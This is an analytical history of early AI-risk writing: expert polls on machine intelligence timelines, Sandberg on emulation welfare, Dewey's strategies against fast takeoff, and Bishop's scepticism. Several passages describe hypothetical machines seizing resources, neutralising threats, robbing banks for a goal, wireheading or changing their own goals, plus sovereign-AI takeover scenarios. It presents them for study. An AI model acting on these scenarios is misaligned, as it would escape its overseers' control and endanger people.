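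Kornai acknowledged other difficulties. A machine might not recognise humans as agents, just as most people who use earthworms for bait do not think of them as agents. It might use simpler machines to do what its own principles forbid. It could even accept human rights and still decide that the moral course was to remove all of humanity except one family, like Noah's, and start again. The proposal therefore fails as a reply to the orthogonality thesis unless someone can show that a rational agent must act on moral conclusions. Müller and Cannon's later criticism of Bostrom did not show this either.

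### Sandberg on brain emulations that might suffer

The remaining paper, *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014), considers harm done by humans rather than the usual worry about harm done by machines. It asks how people should treat software that copies a brain. Scientists would probably emulate animals before humans, partly because virtual mice could replace living ones in experiments. But if the emulated mice can feel pain, experimenting on them may be just as cruel.

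Nobody knows how to test whether software can suffer, and philosophers disagree about whether it could. Sandberg proposed assuming that any emulation might have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes him summarizing this rule as "better safe than sorry". People can follow it without believing that the software is conscious.

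Researchers would give virtual mice virtual painkillers, or leave out the systems that produce pain. In principle, they could block pain perfectly in an emulation, which no drug can do in a living animal. Gizmodo reported from one of his talks that emulated brains would also need virtual bodies and surroundings, and that scientists might have to make the surroundings more interesting if the animals were bored.

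Size is a poor guide to which simulations deserve this care. The largest simulations in 2014 had billions of simplified neurons but little structure. Sandberg was more concerned about CyberChild, a simulated infant with 21 neurons in each brain region, because its many regions formed a fairly complex network and it was in some ways more like a whole organism.

Human emulations raise harder questions. The publisher's press release on Cision, *Can software suffer?*, lists several from the paper, including what happens if someone "kills" one copy and leaves others running. Deleting the copy ends a life if a person is a particular stream of experience, but it may be closer to losing a day's memories if a person is a pattern that several computers can hold. Sandberg also considered emulations with mental illnesses. He argued, in a passage MercatorNet quotes, that it would be wrong to switch off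 such an emulation if it would be wrong to let the corresponding human die. Failed experiments might then leave many software "patients" that someone would have to look after.

Sandberg's rule is sensible for an accurate emulation of a mouse but less helpful for an inaccurate one, which could suffer in ways the original never did. Virtual painkillers might not work on it, and researchers could hardly test them without risking the pain they were trying to prevent. Following the rule could also become very expensive, since people would have to protect systems that may feel nothing. Inexpensive precautions such as leaving out pain are the easiest to justify, and keeping thousands of damaged emulations running indefinitely is the hardest.

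### What became of the proposals

Potapov and Rodionov's paper was the most formal of the six. Goertzel specified a design but argued informally that it would work, and Kornai gave a philosophical argument and a plan for proving it. Brundage's and Sandberg's papers were philosophical, while Yampolskiy's was mainly a survey of other people's solutions.

Learning values instead of fixing a reward became a major line of research, though much of it developed independently of the journal issue. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treated rewards as evidence about what an agent should value. They added a constraint on the agent's actions, based on its beliefs, that removes the incentive to wirehead without requiring designers to list forbidden actions. AI companies later trained language models using rewards from a separate neural network that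 had learned from human judgements. These language models learn partly from people, as Potapov and Rodionov wanted, but training still pushes them towards a high score, which is the danger Potapov and Rodionov had warned about.

Kornai's plan also had followers. In 2018 the logicians David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller published a version of Gewirth's argument that they had checked with Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs. Such a check can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that a machine will act on the conclusion.

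A decade after GOLEM, Goertzel returned to the problem of goal drift in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), looking for ways either to keep a system's goals stable or to let them change in moderation. Yampolskiy's 2014 paper had stressed goal changes made by mistake, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that a machine might deliberately change its goals to bargain better or resist blackmail.

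## The 2013 Oxford conference and its poll of experts

Müller held the second PT-AI conference at St Antony's College, Oxford, on 21 and 22 September 2013, nine months after AGI-Impacts and while the JETAI issue was still in preparation. The call for the first conference had not mentioned superintelligence, but the second conference included it in a list of 21 themes for papers.

PT-AI's *Programme* (2013) lists eight keynotes and 34 section talks, and only one of these 42 was squarely about long-term risk. In Thessaloniki, four of the 52 talks had been. Müller himself gave the one in Oxford, on a poll of experts he had run with Bostrom. Researchers who worried about catastrophe may have thought AGI-Impacts was a better place for their papers, and neither Armstrong nor Yampolskiy spoke at PT-AI this time.

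Three other talks came fairly close to the subject. Brundage discussed how AI researchers could choose their goals responsibly. Scheutz argued that robots in hospitals and on battlefields would need moral abilities. Despite its title, Robin Zebrowski's "The Machine Uprising Has Been Delayed (Again)" was about why AI had made so little progress. Zebrowski blamed a mistaken picture of the mind as confined to the head.

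### Russell, Dennett and Floridi

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the opening keynote on bounded optimality. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, but no real computer can work that out for most decisions. A boundedly optimal agent runs the program that gets the best results possible on its hardware. In chess, for example, it would stop considering a move once further thought was unlikely to improve its play enough to justify the time.

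This matters for Omohundro's chess robot, which he had assumed to be fully rational, because a bounded robot might never plan a bank robbery. Russell's abstract does not mention danger, but he was blunter in his comment on the poll, reproduced in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He wrote that intelligence would be harder to control than engineered organisms because it is so general, and that it was time for the field "to grow up". In 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, signed a newspaper warning about AI.

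Dennett's closing keynote was about the kind of computer a brain might be. According to PT-AI's published abstracts, he thought AI designs were too orderly, because neurons differ from one another and control in the brain works more like political bargaining than a chain of command. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that information technology was reshaping the world to suit machines.

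### One chapter on risk

Müller (2016) published the conference papers as *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of about 570 pages in the Synthese Library, a long-running philosophy series. Its 33 chapters are his introduction, 26 of the 34 section talks, three chapters by three of the keynote speakers and three by people who had not been on the programme. The poll is the last of four chapters in the part on ethics. It fills 19 pages, about 3 per cent of the book, and no other chapter is mainly about catastrophe.

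In *New Developments in the Philosophy of AI*, the book's introduction, Müller (2016) wrote that the long-term risks of AI "now appear to be a worthy concern". The rest of the book shows little sign of that concern. It made the case for the subject to philosophers mainly through one set of numbers, which Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence* two years earlier.

### Why Müller and Bostrom ran a poll

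Some people expected superintelligence within decades and thought it dangerous, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to find out how opinion was divided. They knew that predictions about AI had a poor record, and wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" rather than obtain sound forecasts.

Earlier polls had mostly been small, and their results varied with who was polled. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about intelligent machines. Of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. At a conference at Dartmouth in 2006, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human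 intelligence. Forty-one per cent chose "more than 50 years" and the same share chose "never". But when Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050.

### Four groups

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. Each received an email with a personal link and up to two reminders, except the Greek researchers, whom they could reach only through a mailing list.

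| Group | Invited | Replied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI: participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100: the most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The poll probably had slightly fewer than 170 respondents, because anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both. The main discipline was computer science for 107 respondents and philosophy for 20.

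The questions used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents would have associated those words with particular groups. They also wanted a definition based on what a machine does, leaving aside whether it understands anything.

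They asked four main questions:

1. Which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI?
2. By what year would you see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that HLMI exists, assuming that science continues without major disruption?
3. If HLMI exists, how likely is it that within 2 years, and within 30 years, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions?
4. If HLMI exists, how good or bad will its overall impact on humanity be in the long run?

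### The answers

Respondents could choose several approaches in answer to the first question. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48 per cent, followed by neural networks at 40 per cent, faster hardware at 37 per cent and large datasets at 36 per cent. The systems that later succeeded combined the last three. The groups differed most on whole brain emulation, which 46 per cent of the AGI group chose and nobody in TOP100 did.

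The medians for the second and third questions were:

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

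The mean date for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, much later than the median. The median is the better summary because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years. But Müller and Bostrom left out the people who ticked "never", 7 at the 50 per cent mark and 28 at the 90 per cent mark. Including them would hardly change the 50 per cent date but could make the 90 per cent date noticeably later.

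The overall median of 2040 is the same as that of the AGI group, which supplied 42 per cent of the replies. Every other group's median was 2048 or 2050. The average of the four group medians, which weights each group equally, is 2047.

Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is true of the pooled answers, but the most cited researchers gave superintelligence within that time only an even chance.

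For the last question, respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. These are the average probabilities:

| Group | Extremely good | Fairly good | Roughly neutral | Fairly bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
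| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

For all respondents, the last two columns add up to the 31 per cent that Müller and Bostrom reported for a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is the average probability that respondents gave, not the share who expected such an outcome. A few very pessimistic respondents can raise an average considerably, and Müller and Bostrom did not publish medians for this question.

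The PT-AI and AGI groups put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18 and 24 per cent, while the other two groups put it at 6 and 8 per cent. Müller and Bostrom explained the gap by calling the first two groups "theoretical" and the other two "technical", but they also wrote that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. A more obvious difference is that people in the first two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

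### The people who did not reply

The response rates fit the same pattern. The first two groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that respondents in these groups knew who was asking, and that most people in the other two probably did not.

The invitation to the TOP100 group warned that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". Of the 100 people invited, 29 replied, and about 15 of them thought there was an even chance of HLMI by 2050 or earlier. From the replies alone, the number of the 100 most cited researchers who held that view could be anywhere from about 15, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a later date or "never", to about 86, if they would all have given 2050 or earlier.

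Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and allowed Müller and Bostrom to quote him. His refusal illustrates the poll's most likely bias, since people who find the idea confused have the least reason to estimate a date.

To test whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The one from PT-AI gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than the group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but admitted that the sample was very small.

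The check was a good idea, but three people are too few to settle the matter. The other 25 still refused, and their views were the most in doubt.

### What counts as "most professions"?

Several respondents complained about the wording in PT-AI's collection of comments. One pointed out that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if each speciality counts separately, and that machines might already have reached it. Pfeifer found the questions fuzzy and thought he could offer little more than guesses. Müller and Bostrom later agreed that they should have said whether "most" professions meant most kinds of profession or the ones in which most people work.

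The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke objected that the last two questions forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume that it would exist. He also wanted an option for doubters in the first question. That question did have a similar option, "No method will ever contribute to this aim", which about 30 people ticked. Yet only seven people ticked "never" for an even chance of HLMI, so at least 23 must have either skipped that part or given a date for HLMI after saying that no method would contribute to it. Some respondents evidently did not interpret the questions quite as Müller and Bostrom intended.

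The computer scientist J. Mark Bishop thought machines might master separate professions but would never combine them as people do, so he answered "never" and zero. He also suspected that the people polled were too optimistic about progress.

People later changed the definition when they cited the results. In his editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller wrote that "technical experts" saw a better than even chance that a machine would surpass humans "in nearly all respects" by 2050. The respondents, 20 of whom were philosophers, had given dates for a machine that matches a typical human in most professions, which is much less demanding.

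Müller and Bostrom concluded that superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad, which is reason enough to study it. They also argued, more modestly, that they knew of no compelling reason to expect progress to stop or superintelligent machines to be good for humanity. This second argument is better, and it does not depend on the poll.

### Later surveys

Ten years later, in October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put similar questions to a much larger group of AI researchers, surveying 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a related question to its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

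| | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine can do | Most professions as well as a typical human | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| 10% chance | 2022 | 2027 | n/a |
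| 50% chance | 2040 | 2047 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years | 10% | 10% | n/a |
| Superintelligence within 30 years | 75% | 60% | n/a |

The 2026 panel gave only an 80 per cent chance that such a machine would appear before 2100. Allowing for this, the panel put the overall chance at 50 per cent by roughly 2057.

The dates in the first two columns are similar, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 were considering a much harder target, so they were more optimistic about progress than the people Müller and Bostrom asked. Researchers' views had also changed quickly. A smaller survey in 2022 gave a date of 2060 for the same target, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did.

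Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of wording, which Müller and Bostrom had not done. Respondents gave an even chance of automating every task by 2047, but of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two dates should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also asked half the respondents for the years that matched fixed probabilities, as Müller and Bostrom had, and the other half for the probabilities at fixed years. The first half expected an even chance of HLMI in 17 years and the second half in 34. Müller and Bostrom's choice of format may therefore have made their dates a good deal earlier.

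One of the 2023 questions asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean answer was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent. The mean is close to Müller and Bostrom's 18 per cent for existential catastrophe, and the much lower median suggests that their average may also have concealed a lower median. The same paper shows that results depend heavily on who is recruited, since people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a nearly identical question.

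Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included criticism of how such questions prompt respondents to think about extinction. The same criticism applies to Müller and Bostrom, who printed "existential catastrophe" next to their worst option. An open question can avoid this problem. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with the other surveys, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

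### The forecasts of late 2026

Experts had usually revised their predicted dates too slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had done worse. Experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave this an 81 per cent chance and another quarter only 30 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?".

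By November 2026 some forecasters expected machines far more capable than HLMI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused most of the increase. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration this large by November had been less than 4 per cent even under their most aggressive model.

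That estimate is about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other forecasts that had moved closer after METR's report and included a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

If these forecasters are right, the median estimate in the 2012–13 poll was more than ten years too late. But the poll did not rule out such an early date. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and a straight line between them gives about 21 per cent by 2027.

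Forecasters disagree more about how quickly superintelligence would follow high-level machine intelligence. In both 2013 and 2023, the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that it would follow within two years. Lifland and colleagues thought that the step from AI that replaces the best AI researchers to machines better than top experts at nearly everything might take only months.

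## The 2016 book on AI risk and its two opposed new chapters

Readers downloaded papers from the 2014 JETAI issue about 20,000 times in its first year, and three of the journal's five most downloaded papers came from it. Müller reports in his 2016 editorial that the publishers therefore suggested republishing the issue as a book with some recent material. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from CRC Press, reprints the nine journal papers and adds a chapter by Daniel Dewey of FHI and another by J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, who had answered "never" in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

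The book therefore exists because readers were interested, not necessarily because they agreed. The publisher's press release about chess robots and Judgment Day may have attracted some of them. Müller calls the book the first edited volume on the risks of AI. That is fair if he means a volume entirely about risk, since only one of the four parts of *Singularity Hypotheses* was about danger.

### Dewey on surviving every project

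In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) supposes that at some point every AI project will carry some risk of catastrophe from a fast takeoff, a rise to superintelligence too quick for people to intervene. Humanity would have to survive each project in turn, so its chance of survival would fall exponentially until something ended the period of risk.

If each project independently has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. With two invented values of p, the chances are:

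| Number of projects | Survival if each carries a 1% risk | Survival if each carries a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Making every project ten times safer lets humanity survive about ten times as many, but its chance of survival still falls towards zero as the number of projects grows. A safe first project does not help unless it affects the later ones.

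The result would be different if the risk per project kept shrinking. If it started at 1 per cent and halved each time, the chance of surviving every project, however many there were, would be about 98 per cent. Dewey therefore needs a reason to think that some projects will remain dangerous, and he argues that many developers may be unable or unwilling to pay for a robust solution to the control problem.

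In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) imagined people accidentally misusing a system that is extremely good at inference and planning. The system would pursue intermediate goals like those on Bostrom's list. Because it would spread its infrastructure and neutralise threats, the effects would be global.

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), Turchin, Denkenberger and Green credit Dewey with exploring this problem of "other AIs". They use the term "local solution" for a method that makes one system safe. Goertzel's GOLEM is local in this sense because, even if it kept its goals perfectly, someone else could build a machine of a different design.

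### Four ways to end the risk

Dewey thought a strategy for ending the risk should still work if governments nationalised, regulated or restricted AI projects. It should also account for the extra work of controlling an AI once people know how to build one, and for developers who skip that work. He found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly succeed.

International coordination relies on governments' interest in avoiding disaster. The main difficulty is enforcement. Turchin and colleagues argue that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would need much tighter and faster controls, and would amount to a world government for AI. They doubt that states would create one because of a theory, before any spectacular accident. If the takeoff is fast, the first such accident could leave no chance to create one afterwards. Governments could instead restrict something scarce,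 such as chip factories, of which the world had about 200 in 2019. But there may already be enough computers to build a dangerous AI.

A sovereign AI is a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale. It could stop dangerous projects without waiting for a treaty, but its designers would have to get its values right the first time, since nobody could overrule it later. It would also have the permanent, concentrated power that Hanson feared in his exchange with Muehlhauser and Salamon.

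**An AI-empowered project** leaves people in charge and gives them enough power to stop everyone else, so the people, rather than the AI, must be fit to govern. Turchin and colleagues warn that the prospect of using the first AI to take over the world would give states a reason to militarise the technology. A military race would also pressure developers to skip safety work.

**Some other decisive technological advantage** might let a group end the risk before anyone builds a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues mention a possible example, in which a nuclear power uses narrow AI to strengthen its first-strike ability and then unifies the world. That would postpone the control problem but risk nuclear war.

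Dewey did not strongly favour any of the four. When Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Dewey commented that all the strategies looked "really hard to achieve" and that people should keep their options open. Soares saw hope only in a safe AGI powerful enough to prevent dangerous systems from undergoing an intelligence explosion, or in a very large amount of global coordination. He thought the first slightly more promising.

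In his 2014 slides, Dewey said a complete solution was probably too hard to plan because people knew too little. He suggested research that would leave future decision-makers better informed, better able to coordinate and better equipped technically. He took climate science as his model and warned that the process might take tens to hundreds of years. This advice is sensible if the dangerous projects are far off, but it would help little if they are close.

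People were still proposing coordination in 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Delay alone would not end Dewey's period of risk, and spreading power might increase the number of projects that could cause a catastrophe. The plan would help most if people used the extra years to make every project much safer or to establish lasting controls.

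### Bishop on what computers lack

Bishop thought there would be no superintelligence to control. His *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* was a response to Stephen Hawking, who had told a television interviewer in December 2014 that AI would redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans. Bishop gave three arguments that computation alone cannot reproduce the human mind.

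The first is about consciousness, and he calls it "Dancing with Pixies":

1. Suppose a robot feels something because its computer runs a certain program.
2. With a fixed input, one run of the program is just a sequence of states, such as A, B, C.
3. A rock also passes through a sequence of physical states. If none of them repeats, someone can pair the first with A, the second with B and the third with C.
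4. Under this pairing, the rock carries out the same computation as the robot.
5. The rock must therefore have the same feeling, and so must a cup of tea and everything else.
6. That is absurd, so the robot does not feel anything because of its program.

One objection is that the computer would have behaved differently given different input, whereas the rock would not. A defender of the argument can ask why a robot's feelings should depend on inputs it never received. Philosophers still disagree about this.

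Bishop applied Searle's Chinese room argument about understanding to neural networks. In 2012 a Google network learned to pick out cats after processing 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. Bishop denied that it understood the images. He added that researchers could cause such a network to misclassify a picture by making imperceptible changes to the picture, and that the same changes could fool another network trained on different pictures.

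The third argument, from the physicist Roger Penrose, is that human mathematical insight is not computation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical statement unproved. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, although a machine bound by the system cannot prove it. But the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. Nobody can simply see that a very complicated system is consistent. Bishop acknowledged that critics had attacked the argument extensively, and left the details to other works.

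He concluded that there would always be a "humanity gap", meaning that computers would improve at particular tasks, but a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than that AI alone. He also argued that a machine without consciousness, understanding or insight has no goals of its own, only apparent goals that reflect its designer's wishes. It would therefore have no basis for subjugating humanity unless an engineer programmed it to.

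### Artificial stupidity

Bishop himself feared weapons that choose to attack without human intervention. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and doubted that such weapons could reliably obey the laws of war. They would have to distinguish combatants from civilians, judge what response is proportionate, and decide whether force is necessary. He quotes an example from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

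Bishop also feared that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict before anyone stopped them. In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. He imagined that robot armies on the border between North and South Korea could similarly escalate a small incursion into nuclear war. South Korea had already installed armed robots there, though the report he quotes says people operated them remotely.

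Bishop dismissed the risk from superintelligence, but he wrote that existing AI systems already posed a real "existential threat" through what he called "artificial stupidity". Müller therefore describes Bishop's view inaccurately when he writes in the editorial that Bishop sees no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI. The publisher makes the same mistake in its description of Müller's book, where it writes that Bishop explains why "there is no need to worry".

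### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

Bishop's first two arguments do not limit what a machine can do. "Dancing with Pixies" implies that a rock also carries out a run of a chess program, but a rock cannot play chess. If the argument works, it separates consciousness from ability. Searle's room likewise gives perfect answers without understanding them, so it could also write a persuasive letter or plan a bank robbery.

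Defenders of the argument for catastrophe say such behaviour is enough. Soares pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue was not sentient, and he suspected that more dangerous machines could also achieve goals without consciousness. His colleague Rob Bensinger added that an AI could steer events in the world as Deep Blue steers pieces on a board, even if it had "goals" only in the same limited sense. Soares thought MIRI's task would be harder if consciousness were necessary, because the machine would deserve moral consideration.

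A machine is not necessarily safe because its goals come from its designer. Deep Blue's designers wanted it to win, but they did not choose its moves. Omohundro's chess robot, in the same book, has only the goal its designers gave it, and it robs banks to achieve that goal. Bishop most needed to answer Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, but he cites neither of them. The humanity gap does not protect people either. A person and an AI together may be stronger than the AI alone, but only while the AI cooperates.

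Bishop's best answer is that a machine without understanding could never behave intelligently enough to be a superintelligence. The soldier in his example recognises the mother's intentions because he knows what fear is like, and a machine trying to outwit humanity would have to understand people at least as well. If he is right, defenders who say "suppose it behaves superintelligently" are assuming what they need to prove.

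This makes the dispute partly a matter of evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese room argument. Bishop needs to explain why a machine without understanding must eventually fail. He suggests that meaning depends on having a body and living in a society, and that putting a computer into a "tin can robot" would not be enough. He and Slawomir Nasuto even denied real understanding to robots controlled by living neurons, because the experimenter's manipulations, rather than the cells' own needs, drive the connection between sensing and movement. If understanding depends on bodily needs, it is hard to see why planning or persuasion would require it.

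By late 2026, the evidence was heavily against Bishop's answer. Machines could do creative mathematics and influence people without a human body. AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average.

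These results do not show that the machines are conscious, or that they understand in Searle's sense. They do not refute Penrose either, because his claim is about truths that a given formal system cannot prove, and a computer-checked proof stays inside such a system. But machines can solve very hard open problems without any insight that humans may have and they lack. Bishop's worry about weapons also remains, since a more capable machine can still misread a situation or escalate it too quickly.

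### "Normal ethics" and "existential risks"

Müller thought the two new chapters illustrated an emerging divide between "normal ethics", which stresses the challenges for AI, and "existential risks", which stresses the challenges for humanity. He complained that the second tradition ignored cognitive science. He wrote that Bostrom had "literally dispensed with" consciousness and mental content in a footnote in *Superintelligence*, and had not mentioned embodied cognition.

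These labels combine two disagreements, one about whether present or future harms matter more and one about whether a machine needs a mind to be dangerous. Someone can believe that machines will never be conscious and still fear superintelligence, as Soares's reply shows. Bishop does not fit neatly under "normal ethics", because the harm he feared most was nuclear war.

Müller argued that the two sides should talk to each other. He thought critics such as Dreyfus probably had something to teach about the long-term future of AI, and that AI's actual successes probably did too. Superintelligence might never arrive, as Bishop believed, or it might well arrive, as Bostrom believed. While both were possible, Müller argued, people should study the consequences of superintelligence and also take the arguments about AI's limits seriously. He repeated his 2014 warning that such work could look like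 theological speculation, and added that it could also look like "ideological fervour".

The subject of Bishop's chapter does bear on Dewey's first strategy. Bishop's committee took part in the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. By late 2026, governments had been talking for twelve years without agreeing on a binding treaty. Dewey's strategy would require them to agree on much stricter controls before anyone had built the machine those controls were meant to prevent.

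## Who wrote, edited and paid

Twelve of the 14 authors in Müller's 2016 book had already appeared in the JETAI issue that it reprinted, and several had also written for the earlier collections. Counting volumes therefore overstates the size of the literature on AI risk. Across the seven main venues, 25 people wrote the articles and chapters on the subject, and 11 of them worked at FHI or MIRI.

The table counts people who wrote a full article or chapter mainly about dangers from advanced AI or ways to prevent them. Each person counts once per venue. The JETAI issue and the 2016 book were entirely about risk, so all their authors count. Editorials and short replies do not count. "Sceptics" are people who wrote a full article, on any part of the subject, against the singularity or against worrying about superintelligence.

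| Venue | Authors on AI risk | Main fields | At FHI or MIRI | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012 | 3 | AI, economics | 0 | About 7, by Chalmers's count |
| *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012 | 9 | Computing, economics, MIRI staff | 4 (44%) | 9, in the part headed "Skepticism" |
| *Minds and Machines*, 2012 and 2015 | 4 | Philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience, law | 3 (75%) | 1 (Dreyfus) |
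| Thessaloniki proceedings, 2012 | 2 | Mathematics, computing | 1 (50%) | 0 |
| JETAI, 2014 | 12 | Mostly computing | 4 (33%) | 0 |
| Papers from the second PT-AI conference, 2016 | 2 | Philosophy | 2 (100%) | 0 |
| *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016 | 14 | Mostly computing | 5 (36%) | 1 (Bishop) |
| All, each person once | 25 | | 11 (44%) | |

The rule leaves out Chalmers's article, because only part of it was about danger, and Shulman and Bostrom's article on evolution. Including both would make the total 12 out of 27, which is still 44 per cent. Counting people who worked with MIRI unpaid or part-time would raise the share. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a list of the institute's publications, names Yampolskiy and Fox as research associates, and adding them would bring the total to 13 out of 25.

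Only two of the 25, Bostrom and Müller, were professional philosophers. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy until it closed in April 2024, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts, so its mathematicians and neuroscientists had a philosophy affiliation. The sceptics included more professional philosophers, among them Dreyfus, Proudfoot and Prinz.

Excluding reprints, seven people wrote full articles, on any subject, for three or more of the venues. Yampolskiy and Selmer Bringsjord each wrote for four, and Armstrong, Sandberg, Bostrom, Ben Goertzel and Bishop each wrote for three. Two of the seven, Bringsjord and Bishop, were sceptics, although their chapters in the PT-AI books were mainly about other subjects. Yampolskiy wrote the most about risk, with five of the 28 separate articles and chapters.

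### Müller and Bostrom

Müller edited every publication in the table after 2012 except the issue of *Minds and Machines* with Danaher's paper. He and Bostrom were also connected in several ways:

| Event or publication | Müller | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference, 2011 | Organiser, and a fellow at Oxford | Invited speaker, member of the programme committee, director of an Oxford programme that sponsored it |
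| *Minds and Machines* issue, 2012 | Guest editor | Contributor |
| AGI-Impacts, 2012 | Academic organiser | Academic organiser |
| Poll of experts, 2012–13 | Co-author | Co-author |
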